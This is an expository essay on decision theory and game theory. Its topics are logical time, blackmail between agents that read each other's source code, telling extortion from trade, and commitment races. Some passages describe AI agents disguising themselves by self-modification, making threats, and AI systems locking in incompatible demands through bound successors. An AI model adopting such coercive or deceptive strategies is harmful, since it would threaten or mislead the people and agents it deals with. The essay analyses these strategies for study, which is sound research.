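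Suppose that a predictor with a strong logic forecasts what an agent with a weaker logic will do, but the agent can search through proofs of any length. The predictor is then later in logical time when measured by strength of logic, while the agent is later when measured by proof length. The agent sees the predictor's calculation as short, and therefore early in logical time, so it treats the forecast as something it cannot influence. An observer with the stronger logic can see that the forecast depends on what the agent does, and that agents who acted as if they controlled the forecast would do better.

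Two agents could thus agree about every proof and still disagree about who comes first. If the Baron is the predictor, his forecast comes first by length, so the Countess should take his threat as given. But her decision comes first by strength, so he should take her refusal as given. Each gains if both use the dimension that puts him or her first. A reader of Demski's proposal asked when agents would have an incentive to use compatible notions of logical time, and the model provides no such incentive.

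Demski thought that the two dimensions, length and strength, could be merged with logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them with more computing time. It gradually learns to predict what stronger logics would prove, so computing time can stand in for both dimensions. An early forecast may be very reliable, but it can always be wrong, because the later agent adds some information. This removes the strict loop but does not determine which agent wins. Demski noted that agents who reason this way roughly converge on correlated equilibria, in which the players' acts may be statistically linked. In Chicken, these include the equilibrium in which the first driver swerves and the one in which the second does.

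### Dai and Yudkowsky on who goes first

The dispute over logical order predates the term. In August 2009, Wei Dai proposed a game that he thought an agent would lose if it followed timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory that Yudkowsky was then developing. Such an agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs.

Omega, a powerful and honest being, has built two AIs that follow this theory and cannot modify themselves. One wants to make paperclips and the other staples, so neither cares about the other's goal. You design and submit a third AI, and Omega shows your AI's source code to the other two. Omega then picks two of the three at random to play a single Prisoner's Dilemma, and neither player knows which opponent it has drawn. The first number is the payoff of the player on the left.

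| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **Player defects** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

If you submit an AI that follows CDT, it will defect, because defecting gives it 1 more whatever the other player does. Each of Omega's two AIs is equally likely to face your AI or the other Omega AI, and knows that the other Omega AI will reason as it does. If it cooperates, so does the other, and it gets 5 from that AI and 0 from yours, an average of 2.5. If it defects, so does the other, and it gets 1 from either opponent. Omega's AIs therefore cooperate, and your AI gets 6. If you submit a timeless AI instead, all three reason alike and cooperate, and yours gets 5. Dai concluded that you should submit the CDT agent, even if you follow the timeless theory yourself.

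Yudkowsky asked what would happen if Omega's AIs tried to deter you from submitting a CDT agent by defecting whenever they saw that you had. The possible outcomes are listed below, with your AI's payoff first and the average payoff of Omega's AIs second.

| | AIs cooperate regardless | AIs defect if they see CDT |
|---|---|---|
| **You submit CDT** | 6, 2.5 | 1, 1 |
| **You submit a timeless AI** | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |

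This has the same structure as the Baron and Countess's game of commitments. Submitting a CDT agent corresponds to making the threat, and defecting in response corresponds to refusing to pay. There are again two pure equilibria: in one, you submit the CDT agent and the AIs accept it, and in the other, their policy of defecting deters you. Dai asked how to choose between them. Yudkowsky called the question of who acts first in such negotiations an open problem, and Dai agreed that backward induction on the physical order of moves would not answer it.

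Dai then changed the game so that you play for yourself. Omega's AIs receive a copy of your source code and move before you do, but you can modify yourself before they see the code. He argued that a timeless agent would use this chance to turn itself into a CDT agent. The AIs might try to deter it by resolving to defect against any agent that did this, but the agent might resolve to modify itself anyway. Whichever side's decision came first logically would win, and Dai asked what would happen if neither did.

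Yudkowsky answered that self-modification adds nothing here. A timeless agent with good reason to turn itself into something that defects would have equally good reason to defect without modifying itself. "Defect" can replace "modify yourself" at every step of the argument, and the AIs' policy of deterrence would apply to both.

He also thought that Dai's argument assumed what it needed to prove. An AI that defects whatever anyone else does is like a piece of cardboard with "defect" written on it. Timeless agents may go on cooperating if they are unlikely enough to meet the cardboard, and with these payoffs cooperating is better as long as the chance of meeting it is below 80 per cent. The cardboard then does better than they do, but this does not make it more rational. If nobody wrote it, it really does go first, but it cannot adapt to anything. You, however, would submit the cardboard only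 because you expected a certain response from the other players, so your choice depends on theirs and you cannot assume that it comes first.

Dai replied that self-modification, unlike defecting, makes a timeless agent indistinguishable from one that followed CDT from the start. The AIs see only the code after any change, so they cannot single out the players who changed in order to exploit them. Dai added that if everyone knew that most of the players Omega picked were born CDT agents, a threat to punish CDT code would not be very credible, because it would mostly punish players it could never have deterred.

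Vladimir Nesov, another participant, pointed out that others can still guess that a disguise is a disguise. If many agents disguise themselves as agents that started out with CDT, CDT code becomes a sign of disguise and loses its value even for agents that had it from the start. He concluded that first-mover positions are limited and that agents would have to settle among themselves who gets them.

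The payoffs show roughly how limited the resource is. Let *g* be the proportion of players who are timeless agents and would disguise themselves if they could get away with it, and suppose the rest are born CDT agents. If Omega's AIs cooperate regardless, they average 2.5. Suppose instead that they defect whenever they see CDT code, and that timeless players foresee this and keep their own code. The AIs then get 1 against born CDT agents and 5 against timeless agents, for an average of 1 + 4*g*. This is above 2.5 when *g* is more than 3/8, so the disguise is safe only while fewer than three players in eight would use it.

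Yudkowsky and Dai did not settle the argument. Yudkowsky accepted that his theory had no complete account of logical order, and thought this was the real issue. Dai agreed that it was a large part of the problem but doubted that solving it would explain why the less sophisticated agent does better in his game.

### The cost of simulating an opponent

Dai suggested a way to define logical order. If one player can simulate the other, but not the reverse, the player who can be simulated goes first, because it can count on the other's decision responding to its own. The simulator goes second, because by the time it decides it already knows what the other will do. More computing power would then often be a disadvantage. Yudkowsky objected that a rational agent should never regret having more of it, since it can always leave some unused. Dai answered that a timeless agent cannot always do this.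 Its opponents might reason the same way and hold back too, or they might distrust an agent they could not simulate.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a game by Vladimir Slepnev in which the better predictor does worse. A human and an AI each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down, and otherwise neither gets anything. The AI can simulate the human completely, while the human knows only that the AI is a very powerful predictor. The human reasons that the AI will foresee a 9 and settle for 1, so the human writes 9, and the AI does write 1. The human doesn't need to know the details of the AI's reasoning, because the plan requires only a correct general belief about how the AI responds.

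In another of Dai's cases, simulation leaves both players worse off. Two similar agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma in turn, and the second sees the first one's move. An updateless second player still treats their choices as linked after seeing this move, so both can cooperate. But if the second player has enough computing power to work out the first player's move exactly, it has no uncertainty left about the first player and so no correlation to take into account, and it defects. The first player expects this and defects too. With the payoffs from Dai's earlier game, each gets 1 instead of 5.

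One participant asked why the second player would bring this on itself. Dai answered that in his theory it has no choice, because the mathematical intuition subroutine determines whether the simulation runs, and the agent optimizes its own output but not how that subroutine works. Another objection was that the first player's move might depend on the second's, leaving no fixed answer to calculate. Dai replied that the second player could keep simulating until the first ran out of computing time and had to choose something. The first player can foresee defection without running a simulation, as long as it knows that the second will run one.

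*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) uses ordinary game theory to study the costs and benefits of simulation. One player can pay to learn what the other will do and then play a best reply. In one of the paper's games, the payoffs are as follows, with the simulator's first.

| | Other plays L | Other plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulator plays U** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
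| **Simulator plays D** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the other player always does better with L, so the simulator plays D and gets 2. Now suppose someone subsidizes simulation slightly, so that the simulator always uses it. The simulator then responds to L with D, which gives the other player 1, and to R with U, which gives that player 2. The other player is now a Stackelberg leader and switches to R, which reduces the simulator's payoff from 2 to 1, not counting the subsidy.

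If simulation is free but not subsidized, the original outcome is also an equilibrium. The simulator can decline to look, much as Yudkowsky suggested, but it benefits only if the other player expects it not to look. That expectation may be hard to sustain, because looking can never hurt the simulator once the other player has chosen. The Countess has the same problem if the Baron cannot see her policy of refusal.

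Simulation can also help both sides. In another game, Alice considers letting a company's AI manage her $100,000. If the AI cooperates, she and the company each gain $25,000, but it could instead take everything. Without simulation she stays away, because she expects it to cheat. If she can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI, there is an equilibrium in which the company cheats only 7 per cent of the time and she simulates five times out of six. She gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000. Simulation helps Alice here because it lets the company commit to something she wants, whereas the simulator in the previous game lost because simulation let the other player commit to something the simulator did not want. Kovařík and colleagues also found games in which simulation hurts both players, for example when they can cooperate only if the simulated player keeps some information private.

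Moving second can be an advantage, even in purely competitive games. One of Dai's readers pointed out that a general wants to know the enemy's plans without revealing his own, and Dai added the example of rock-paper-scissors. In threats and Chicken, being first helps because the other player would rather give way than clash.

### A fact or a modeling choice

Some claims about logical order are plainly factual. A program that defects without examining its opponent comes first, because other players can respond to it but it cannot respond to them. Who has whose source code, and who has enough computing power to run it, are also matters of fact. If only the Baron can read the other side's program, and he reads it before choosing, the Countess has good reason to treat his choice as depending on hers.

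These facts do not settle the order when each player's procedure takes account of the other's. Checking which program calls the other may not settle it either. In Dai's example, S and S′ always return the same output, and neither has to call the other. This relation is symmetrical, so there is no more logical reason to say that S′ follows S than that S follows S′. An order appears only when someone supposes a change in one and works out the effect on the other.

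Yudkowsky and Soares compare such suppositions to notes on scratch paper, which an agent constructs from its beliefs to help it decide. They do not claim that the suppositions describe a separate realm of facts. Demski and Garrabrant suspect that correct counterfactuals look easy from outside because whoever writes down a decision problem has already separated the agent from its surroundings. They don't conclude that all hypotheticals are equally good. The agent that takes $5 when it could have had $10 has constructed a bad one, and people somehow avoid the mistake.

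Choosing an order is therefore a modeling choice that can turn out well or badly. When the environment does not react to how the agent models it, as with the two bills, results can show which model is better. In a threat game, the result also depends on the other player's model. When the Countess treats her own policy as prior, she does well if the Baron also treats it as prior, but the result is disastrous if he treats his threat as prior instead. So whether she is "logically first" depends on how he makes decisions, which may depend on what he believes about how she makes hers. Neither can support a claim to be first by appealing to the payoffs or the laws of logic.

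Replacing logical counterfactuals with ordinary probabilities does not remove the problem. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) model agents that predict their own acts along with everything else and treat those acts as evidence about what similar agents will do. Two copies can then cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma without either claiming to come first. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, such agents approach an equilibrium in which each one's policy is nearly optimal given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others. A threat game is harder than a game between copies. The Countess may regard her refusal as evidence that the Baron will back down, while he regards his threat as evidence that she will, and correlation gives neither of them priority because it has no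 direction.

People sometimes settle such questions by convention. In Battle of the Sexes, two players want to choose the same activity, but each prefers a different one. The player whose favorite they agree on gets 2, the other gets 1, and both get 0 if they fail to agree. Hammond (2007), in *Beyond Normal Form Invariance*, discusses experiments in which one player chooses first and the other then chooses without seeing that choice. Pairs settle on the first player's favorite more often than on the second's, even though standard theory treats the game as the same whether the players choose in this order, in the reverse order, or simultaneously.

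Hammond explains the first player's advantage by imagining that this player could speak after choosing. The only credible message would be "I have chosen my favorite, so you should choose it too". Both players can work this out, so the first player doesn't need to send it. The advantage requires no observation or causal influence, because both players know who chose first and expect that order to determine which option they choose. Two programs that predict each other from their source code may not share such an order. Each could propose a rule for deciding who is first, but they would then have to agree on which rule to use.

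## Blackmail between agents that read each other's code

Two programs that read each other's code can agree on which comes first if their designers built the same order into both. *The Blackmail Equation* describes such a pair. Stuart Armstrong wrote it to explain a model that Yudkowsky had presented at a workshop, and warned that any errors were his own.

### The Baron's four tactics

Armstrong calls the Baron's four strategies "tactics". For each tactic, the table shows the Countess's payoff from paying and from refusing, and the outcome if she takes the better option.

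| Tactic | If she pays | If she refuses | Her payoff from paying | Her payoff from refusing | Outcome (Baron, Countess) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-blackmail | He reveals | He stays silent | −110 | 0 | She refuses: 0, 0 |
| Blabbermouth | He reveals | He reveals | −110 | −100 | She refuses: −100, −100 |
| Not-a-word | He stays silent | He stays silent | −10 | 0 | She refuses: 0, 0 |
| Blackmail | He stays silent | He reveals | −10 | −100 | She pays: 10, −10 |

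Each player has to predict the other, which seems to lead to an endless regress. The Baron avoids this by assuming, for each tactic he considers, that the other player already expects it, and then working out her best reply. Blackmail is the only tactic that gets him paid, so he chooses it.

Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer (2007) studied this structure in general in *Commitment and Extortion*. In their framework, a player who commits early can make his act depend on the acts of those who commit later. If he and his opponent each have two possible acts, he has four conditional commitments to choose from. To find the best one, the player picks the outcome he likes most. He commits to doing his part in it if the opponent does theirs, and to doing whatever hurts the opponent most if they do anything else. If the opponent would still rather not comply, the player tries his next-best outcome.

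The method needs only one attempt for the Baron. He would most like to be paid and stay silent. If the Countess refuses, revealing would hurt her most, and she prefers the −10 from paying to the −100 from exposure. The Baron commits first although he acts last, a reversal that Harrenstein and colleagues found wherever players make conditional commitments.

### The two programs

Armstrong also wrote the model as a pair of programs. Let S_B be the Baron's source code and S_C the Countess's. The Baron's program, Baron(S_C), takes her code as its input and works as follows:

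1. Set his payoffs at 10 for a payment and −100 for exposure.
2. Check from S_C whether she would accept his behavior as a fixed fact, and continue if so.
3. List the four tactics.
4. For each tactic, run Countess(tactic, S_B) to get her answer, and calculate his payoff.
5. Choose the tactic with the highest payoff.

The Countess's program, Countess(X, S_B), takes his code and some fact X about the world:

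1. If X implies which tactic he is using, accept that tactic as a fixed fact.
2. Otherwise, run Baron(S_C), stop as soon as it produces a tactic, and accept that tactic as a fixed fact.
3. Set her payoffs at −10 for paying and −100 for exposure.
4. List her two options, to pay or not to pay.
5. Calculate her payoff from each option, given his tactic, and choose the better one.

Suppose she starts with no information about his tactic. Her program goes to step 2 and runs his, which runs hers four times, each time with a different tactic as X. In these inner runs X already contains a tactic, so her program uses step 1 and doesn't run his again. The inner runs return "refuse" for the first three tactics and "pay" for blackmail. These answers are worth 0, −100, 0 and 10 to him, so his program returns "blackmail", and she pays.

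At step 4, the Baron's program lets the Countess's answer vary with his tactic. At steps 1 and 2, her program takes a tactic as input and holds it fixed while comparing her options. It never computes whether he would have chosen a different tactic if she had been disposed to answer differently, although it has his code and could do so. Both programs therefore treat his tactic as prior to her answer.

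Yudkowsky calls the Baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage". One player has this over another if the first can choose tactics that depend on what the second does, evaluates each tactic by assuming that the second will take it as given, and is right about that. Armstrong thought that the predictor in Newcomb's problem has the same advantage. The predictor can adopt the rule of leaving the opaque box empty if the agent takes both boxes, while the agent has no option of the form "take both boxes if the predictor adopts that rule".

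One reader complained that the model assumes away most of the difficulty of blackmail, because it is very hard to commit credibly to something one would clearly rather not do. The assumption is more reasonable for programs than for people. Harrenstein and colleagues observed that a software agent is in effect committed to its specification if nobody can reprogram it while it is running. But the other agent still has to know that the code it has read is the code that will run.

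### Why only one player can have the vantage

At most one of the Baron and the Countess can have the vantage over the other. He has it only if she holds his tactic fixed when she chooses, and she has it only if she lets his tactic vary with her choice. She cannot do both. They might still both believe they have it, but at least one of them would be wrong.

Armstrong originally gave a different argument. Suppose the Countess's program also evaluates each of her policies by running the Baron's program to find his reply. Neither program can finish until the other returns an answer, so neither halts. Armstrong replaced this argument after publication because it applies only to certain naive programs. Other programs might stop after a set number of rounds, or search for proofs about each other. The contradiction over what she holds fixed does not depend on how the programs are written.

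Yudkowsky added in the comments that an endless loop in the Baron's program doesn't really matter to the Countess, because she can decide not to pay without running the program.

Harrenstein and colleagues encountered a similar conflict without using programs. If one player commits to matching the other's choice and the other commits to doing the opposite, no pair of acts satisfies both commitments. They excluded such cases by assuming that the players commit in a given order, but did not discuss what determines the order. In Armstrong's model, the way the programs are written determines it.

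A third player can have the vantage over the Baron while the Baron has it over the Countess. In *The Blackmail Equation*, the Countess's brother, the Archduke, tells the Baron he will shoot him if the Baron adopts the blackmail or blabbermouth tactic, and will leave him alone if he adopts either of the others. The Baron takes this as given and chooses a harmless tactic. There is no circular dependence, because the Archduke's tactic depends on the Baron's but not the reverse.

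In this model, the Archduke has to punish the Baron for adopting the blackmail tactic, not just for revealing the affair, so he must be able to see the tactic even when the Countess pays. Suppose being shot is worth −1,000 to the Baron. If the Archduke shoots him only for revealing the affair, the tactic is still worth 10, because the Countess pays and the Baron never has to reveal anything. If the Archduke shoots him for adopting the tactic, it is worth −990. A commenter thought the Archduke could manage without the vantage by making exposure unacceptable to the Baron and letting both lovers know it. That fails here, but it would work against a Baron whose commitment might give way once keeping it became bad enough for him.

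In a footnote, Armstrong called his argument "a lie", because the true version would be tedious and tricky to spell out. The Countess can imagine the Baron choosing differently, as long as both of them know that this will never influence her decision. She can also have a dozen other options, as long as both know that she cannot use them. The vantage therefore depends on what can affect her answer, not on what she can think about.

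The footnote also mentions a paradox that Armstrong did not pursue. The Baron may know what the Countess will do, and be able to verify it, even though his belief would have been false if he had not held it. Armstrong also removed several steps that inferred that a belief was true because the person who held it was rational, since results in the tradition of Gödel's theorems make such inferences unsafe. The two programs predict each other correctly, but he acknowledged that they would do badly against programs in general and might never halt.

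### Where the Baron's advantage comes from

The first commenter asked what would stop the Countess from committing in advance never to respond to blackmail. Nothing in the payoffs would stop her. If her program always returned "refuse", the Baron's check at step 2 might fail, and Armstrong does not specify what the Baron's program would do next. If it went on to step 4, it would calculate that the four tactics were worth 0, −100, 0 and −100, and would choose one of the two harmless ones.

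The same commenter proposed a more flexible policy. The Countess would refuse anyone who would have left a committed refuser alone, and pay anyone who would have threatened her regardless, unless someone had deliberately made the blackmailer that way to exploit this exception. Another reader objected that she would then pay any ordinary blackmailer. The commenter answered that most ordinary blackmailers do not threaten people they know will never pay. To apply this policy, the Countess would need to know how the Baron came to have his program, which his present code might not show.

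The commenter who thought that whoever precommits first wins added that, if all commitments are public, the Baron's threat shows that the Countess had not committed to refusing.

Nesov replied that neither agent can commit "first" when each can read the other's source code. In his view, making a commitment can only mean revealing a fact about the code. An opponent replied that the Baron can edit his code, load the new version and destroy every copy of the old one. Nesov answered that the edited code would matter only as evidence about the original code, which had produced the edit. His opponent still held that the edit was a real choice, but agreed that it might not benefit the Baron. A wise Countess would refuse to pay a Baron who had edited himself to blackmail her, and he would foresee this and leave his code alone.

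In Armstrong's model, neither agent edits any code. The Baron's tactic comes first in logical time because of what each program holds fixed, and it would do so even if the Countess's program were years older than his.

Another commenter argued that the Baron's advantage was "instrumental and not epistemic", and that he could blackmail the Countess only because her decision algorithm was defective. The programs support the first part of this objection. She learns his tactic with certainty by running his code. After choosing, he can confirm his prediction by running her program, which finishes because it stops running his as soon as it has an answer. Each ends up with a correct model of the other, and she has enough computing power to run his whole program, yet she still pays. If she had the same knowledge but her program always refused, and he could read it, he would gain nothing by threatening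 her.

It is less clear whether her algorithm is defective. One reply was that nobody yet had an algorithm that reliably responded to offers but not to threats, so every algorithm anyone could design would count as defective. The critic thought such a rule was easy to state for rational agents who know all about each other, but hard to extend to cases of uncertainty.

Yudkowsky claimed that the Baron wins if he happens to have the vantage, not that he can always get it, and he did not think the Countess was doomed. Armstrong replied that a Countess in the weaker position cannot raise herself out of it, because if she could stop treating the Baron's choice as fixed, she was never really treating it as fixed. The two claims are compatible, since Armstrong's is about what a given program can do and Yudkowsky's leaves open which program the Countess has.

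### Threatening and refusing

Yudkowsky suggested that the most likely solution was to "respond to offers, not to threats". If refusing a threat had some logical priority over making one, the Countess could expect a rational Baron to recognize this and back down. But the two commitments have much the same form, because each player commits to an outcome that is bad for both unless the other gives in.

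One commenter imagined the Countess going further and promising that, if the Baron blackmailed her, she would reveal the affair herself. That promise is a threat, although its purpose is defensive. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), first given as a lecture in 1959, likewise treats blackmail and deterrence as forms of coercion. In Ellsberg's game, the victim resists or complies, and the threatener then accepts that choice or punishes it. The Baron's threat fits this game, and the Archduke's fits it equally well, with the Baron as the victim.

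Suppose one program always insists on its preferred outcome, while the other runs that program and then makes the best reply. The first program will win. If it belongs to the Baron, the Countess pays, and if it belongs to the Countess, the Baron makes no threat. Someone who saw only the programs' structure, with the acts labeled 0 and 1, could tell which program would win but not which was the blackmailer's.

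Only the Baron has conditional tactics in the model. But exposure would hurt both players equally, so the Countess could make the same threat. A commenter pointed out that after paying, she could blackmail him with the same secret to get her money back, then he could blackmail her again, and so on forever. Armstrong's model prevents this by giving the Baron the last move.

The Countess could also argue that her commitment deserves priority because it only preserves what she already had. But this argument assumes that 0, 0 is the right point of comparison, and the form of the two commitments does not show that it is.

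### Telling blackmail from bargaining

An agent that refuses threats but accepts offers needs to tell them apart. Nesov (2010), in *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, argued that people do this by comparing the available options with a default. In blackmail, someone leaves you with two options that are both worse for you than the default, one of which is better for the blackmailer. In ordinary bargaining, the other side offers you something better than the default. But by the time you have to choose, the default is no longer possible, and you can't work out what it was from the payoffs of the remaining options.

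Suppose the Countess can pay the Baron 10 or lose 100. This is blackmail if he has threatened her and she would otherwise have lost nothing. It is a trade if her house is on fire and he offers to put it out for 10. A known policy of refusing saves her 10 if it deters a blackmailer, but costs her 90 if her house is on fire. Nesov noted that without a default outcome for comparison, refraining from harm can't be distinguished from doing good, so not blowing up someone's car would count as a gift. He suspected that "blackmail" is not a simple property of a decision problem. People may perceive blackmail when they have concluded, without being able to explain why, that they should not cooperate. If so, advice not to give in to blackmail relies mostly on intuition to decide when to refuse.

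Armstrong tried to state the distinction formally in *Extortion and trade negotiations*. The extorter can leave the default in place or make a threat. The victim then surrenders or resists, and after resistance the extorter decides whether to carry out the threat. He requires the following:

- Surrender is the best outcome for the extorter.
- Surrender is worse for the victim than the default.
- Carrying out the threat is worse for the extorter than either not doing so or keeping the default.
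- Carrying out the threat is worse for the victim than the default.

The Baron's blackmail meets all four conditions if both players get 0 by default. If the Countess would have lost 100 by default, it fails the second condition, because paying 10 leaves her better off than the default, and the fourth, because exposure is no worse for her than the default. Armstrong considered the fourth condition essential because ordinary trade is also full of threats, usually to walk away from the deal.

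People can disagree about the default even when they agree about everything else. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans thought the default was a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviet Union thought it was that countries could station missiles on their allies' territory, as the United States had done in Turkey. Armstrong added that once Soviet ships were sailing toward the American blockade, the default seemed to be nuclear war, and almost nothing would count as extortion compared with that. In a pay dispute, the union may take the default to be the company's customary wages, while managers in a declining industry take it to be a profitable company.

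Some proposed tests for blackmail try to do without an agreed default. In *Semi-open thread: blackmail* (2013), Armstrong described someone who contracts to build a car for £100. The contract doesn't mention the color, because the buyer prefers black, and black paint costs £1 while green costs £150. The builder then commits to painting the car green unless the buyer pays another £10. A commenter called this blackmail because the builder would have had no reason to use green paint if the buyer had been a rock. The test works well here, since green paint would cost the builder £149 more and bring him nothing. But Armstrong replied that defining the rock amounts to defining the status quo. The rock might be a machine that automatically offers £10 whenever someone mentions green paint.

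The rock test also departs from the ordinary usage of "blackmail". Suppose a newspaper has offered the Baron $100,000 for the Countess's letters and he offers to sell them to her for $50,000. Most people would call that blackmail, as one commenter noted. But a commitment to refuse would protect her only against someone who had to pay to have the letters published, and the Baron would profit by publishing them whatever she did. This distinction is more useful than the ordinary one for deciding whom to refuse, and it matches Schelling's distinction between a warning and a threat.

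Readers of *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* proposed two related tests, one of which compares what the other person does with what they would have done if they had thought you couldn't respond to incentives. An objector said that such an agent was not well defined, since it would have to respond to something. The test also gives blackmailers a reason to modify themselves. If the Baron makes himself enjoy scandal, he would reveal the affair even if he thought the Countess couldn't respond to incentives, so his threat begins to look like an offer to refrain. To classify it as blackmail, she has to ask whether he would have changed himself if he had not expected her to pay, which is the same question asked about an earlier decision.

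The other test for telling blackmail from trade is whether you would want a reputation for refusing. People want traders to choose them and blackmailers to choose someone else. This test captures why the distinction matters, but it also classes some hard bargaining as blackmail. In the ultimatum game, for example, a player does better if known to reject offers of one cent out of $10. Linsefors argued in *The Game Theory of Blackmail* that every trade contains a game of Chicken, because each side can threaten to call off the deal unless it gets better terms. If the players treat an agreed deal as the default, such a threat becomes blackmail.

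Armstrong, in *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, tried to distinguish extortion from brinkmanship by how other people react. Suppose the Baron is blackmailing twenty people and one refuses to pay. Revealing that person's secret costs him 100, but if it persuades the other nineteen to pay, he collects 190. Someone who uses brinkmanship, wrecking one of twenty business deals to get better terms, gains no such advantage, because the other nineteen partners will avoid dealing with him. Armstrong thought extortion and this kind of brinkmanship were essentially the same when there were only two parties and no audience.

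A reader raised the case of a dominant buyer such as Walmart, which might refuse to deal with suppliers who will not cut their prices. Armstrong placed this closer to extortion because a small supplier has to sell to such a buyer or go out of business. His distinction therefore depends partly on whether the other side can safely refuse to deal, which again requires judging what would happen without an agreement.

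Armstrong thought that picking some default matters more than picking exactly the right one, because people can adjust their behavior once they know what it is. Agents don't get a shared default just by reading each other's code. The Baron's program might list exposure as the default and silence as a service he sells for 10, while the Countess's lists silence as something he already owes her. Each could understand the other's default and still have no reason to adopt it.

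## How disagreement about order produces incompatible commitments

Two players who disagree about the default can each commit to what they think is fair, then discover that the other has done the same. This is easier to see in a game where both players have the same options than in blackmail, where one player makes the threats and the other refuses them.

Two players have 100 to divide. Each can stay flexible or lock in a demand for 60, after which they can't accept less. Two flexible players split the money equally. A flexible player who meets a locked demand accepts the remaining 40, since the alternative is nothing. If both lock in, their demands add up to 120, so they can't agree and neither gets anything.

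| | Other stays flexible | Other locks in |
|---|---|---|
| **Player stays flexible** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **Player locks in** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

### When it pays to lock in

Suppose each player chooses without seeing the other's choice, and let *p* be the probability that the other player locks in. Locking in is worth 60(1 − *p*). Staying flexible is worth 50(1 − *p*) + 40*p*, or 50 − 10*p*. Locking in is therefore better only if *p* is below 1/5.

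The game is a form of Chicken. It has two equilibria in which exactly one player locks in, and a symmetric one in which each locks in with probability 1/5. In the symmetric equilibrium, both lock in 4 per cent of the time, and each player gets 48 on average. Players who know they are choosing independently therefore get only slightly less on average than they would from an equal split.

Suppose each player believes that the other will see its choice and respond to it. Each expects to get 60 by locking in, because it thinks the other will see the demand and accept 40. Staying flexible would bring 50 at most, and only 40 if the other responded by locking in. Both therefore lock in for certain, and both get nothing.

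The players do not have to be sure of this. Let *r* be the probability that a player assigns to the other seeing its choice in time, and suppose the player is certain that an opponent who cannot see it will lock in. Locking in is then worth 60*r*. Staying flexible is worth 40, because the opponent will then lock in whether or not it sees the player's choice. If both players put *r* above 2/3, both lock in.

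Each player is right about how a flexible opponent would respond to a locked demand, but wrongly assumes that the opponent is still flexible. They would avoid a clash if they agreed on whose demand came first, whichever player that was. The first player would then get 60 and the second 40. The second player would get 10 less than from an equal split, but 40 more than from a clash.

Two exact copies that use logical counterfactuals and know they are copies would avoid the problem. Each would compare getting 0 if both locked in with getting 50 if both stayed flexible. The problem arises when each models the other as responding to its demand and overlooks that the other may be reasoning the same way.

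The Center on Long-Term Risk gives a similar example in which two AI systems can each build a successor bound to demand 60 per cent of some resource. Each system needs time to verify what the other has built, so both may lock in the demand before they discover the clash.

The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that it would be enough to make demands revocable, so that a player demands 60 but withdraws the demand on finding that the other side has made an incompatible commitment. A system might fear that others would exploit its willingness to withdraw. The payoffs support this doubt. Suppose two players who both withdraw get 50 each. A player with a revocable demand then gets 60 from a flexible opponent, 50 from another revocable demand and 40 from a firm one. That is never worse than staying flexible and sometimes better, so nobody has reason to stay flexible. But a firm demand gets 60 from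 a revocable one and 0 from another firm one. The players are therefore back in the original game, with revocable demands in place of flexibility, and the threshold is still 1/5.

### How often commitments clash

Economists have studied how often such clashes should occur. In *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) quote a case from Schelling that resembles the Baron's late letter. Two people bargaining by mail each sign a binding offer before receiving the other's, so no sale takes place.

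Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, first analyzed this problem formally. In his model, two players make demands before they know how much they would lose by backing down. If the demands are incompatible, each player learns how much it would lose, but not how much the other would, and then decides whether to stick to its demand.

Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, analyzed a close variant. With probability *q*, backing down costs a player more than the whole amount at stake, and otherwise it costs nothing. For any *q*, there is an equilibrium in which the players fail to agree with probability *q*², the chance that neither can back down. If *q* is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of failure. High demands are then tempting, because a player who can't back down will usually face one who can.

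In a 2008 model by Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen, each attempt to commit has a small cost and succeeds with a fixed probability. Baliga and Sjöström report that both players in this model attempt to commit, and each demands the most that an uncommitted opponent would accept. If there is 100 to divide and neither player gets anything without an agreement, each demands the full 100. The table shows the expected payoffs, before subtracting the cost of an attempt, when half of all attempts succeed and two uncommitted players split the money equally.

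| | Other attempts | Other does not attempt |
|---|---|---|
| **Player attempts** | 37.5, 37.5 | 75, 25 |
| **Player does not attempt** | 25, 75 | 50, 50 |

Attempting a commitment gains a player 12.5 if the other also attempts one and 25 if the other does not. If an attempt costs less than 12.5, both players make one, although both would be better off if neither did. A quarter of the time both attempts succeed, and the money is lost. If an attempt costs between 12.5 and 25, the game becomes Chicken, because an attempt is worth making only if the other player does not make one.

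In the earlier game, a player had a reason to stay flexible, because a flexible player still got 40 against a committed opponent. Here a committed opponent leaves nothing, so a clash is no worse than giving in. Demanding less wouldn't help either, because an uncommitted opponent accepts any demand and an opponent committed to taking everything rejects every demand.

If commitments never fail, a player who knows that the other will commit has no reason to pay for an attempt, so in some equilibria one player commits and takes everything. In the symmetric equilibrium, however, a clash is very likely. If an attempt costs 1, each player commits with probability 0.98, so both commit and lose the money about 96 per cent of the time.

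Baliga and Sjöström applied this kind of model to war and found that a higher cost of fighting can make war more likely. Suppose two states each hold half of a territory worth 100. If they fight, each has an equal chance of winning all of it, and war costs each state 20. Each expects 30 from fighting, so a state that has committed itself can demand up to 70. If war costs each state 40, a committed state can demand up to 90. Suppose also that half of all attempts to commit succeed, and that each state privately knows its own cost of attempting, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20. As the cost of war rises from 20 to 40, the probability that a state attempts to commit rises from 40 to about 67 per cent, and the probability of war rises from 4 to about 11 per cent.

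Baliga and Sjöström give a historical example from the 1750s, when Britain and France sent expeditions and built forts in the Ohio River Valley. According to the historian Patrice Higonnet, both governments wanted to establish claims to the territory, not to start a war. But local commanders did things neither government had foreseen, their forces clashed, and neither side felt able to back down.

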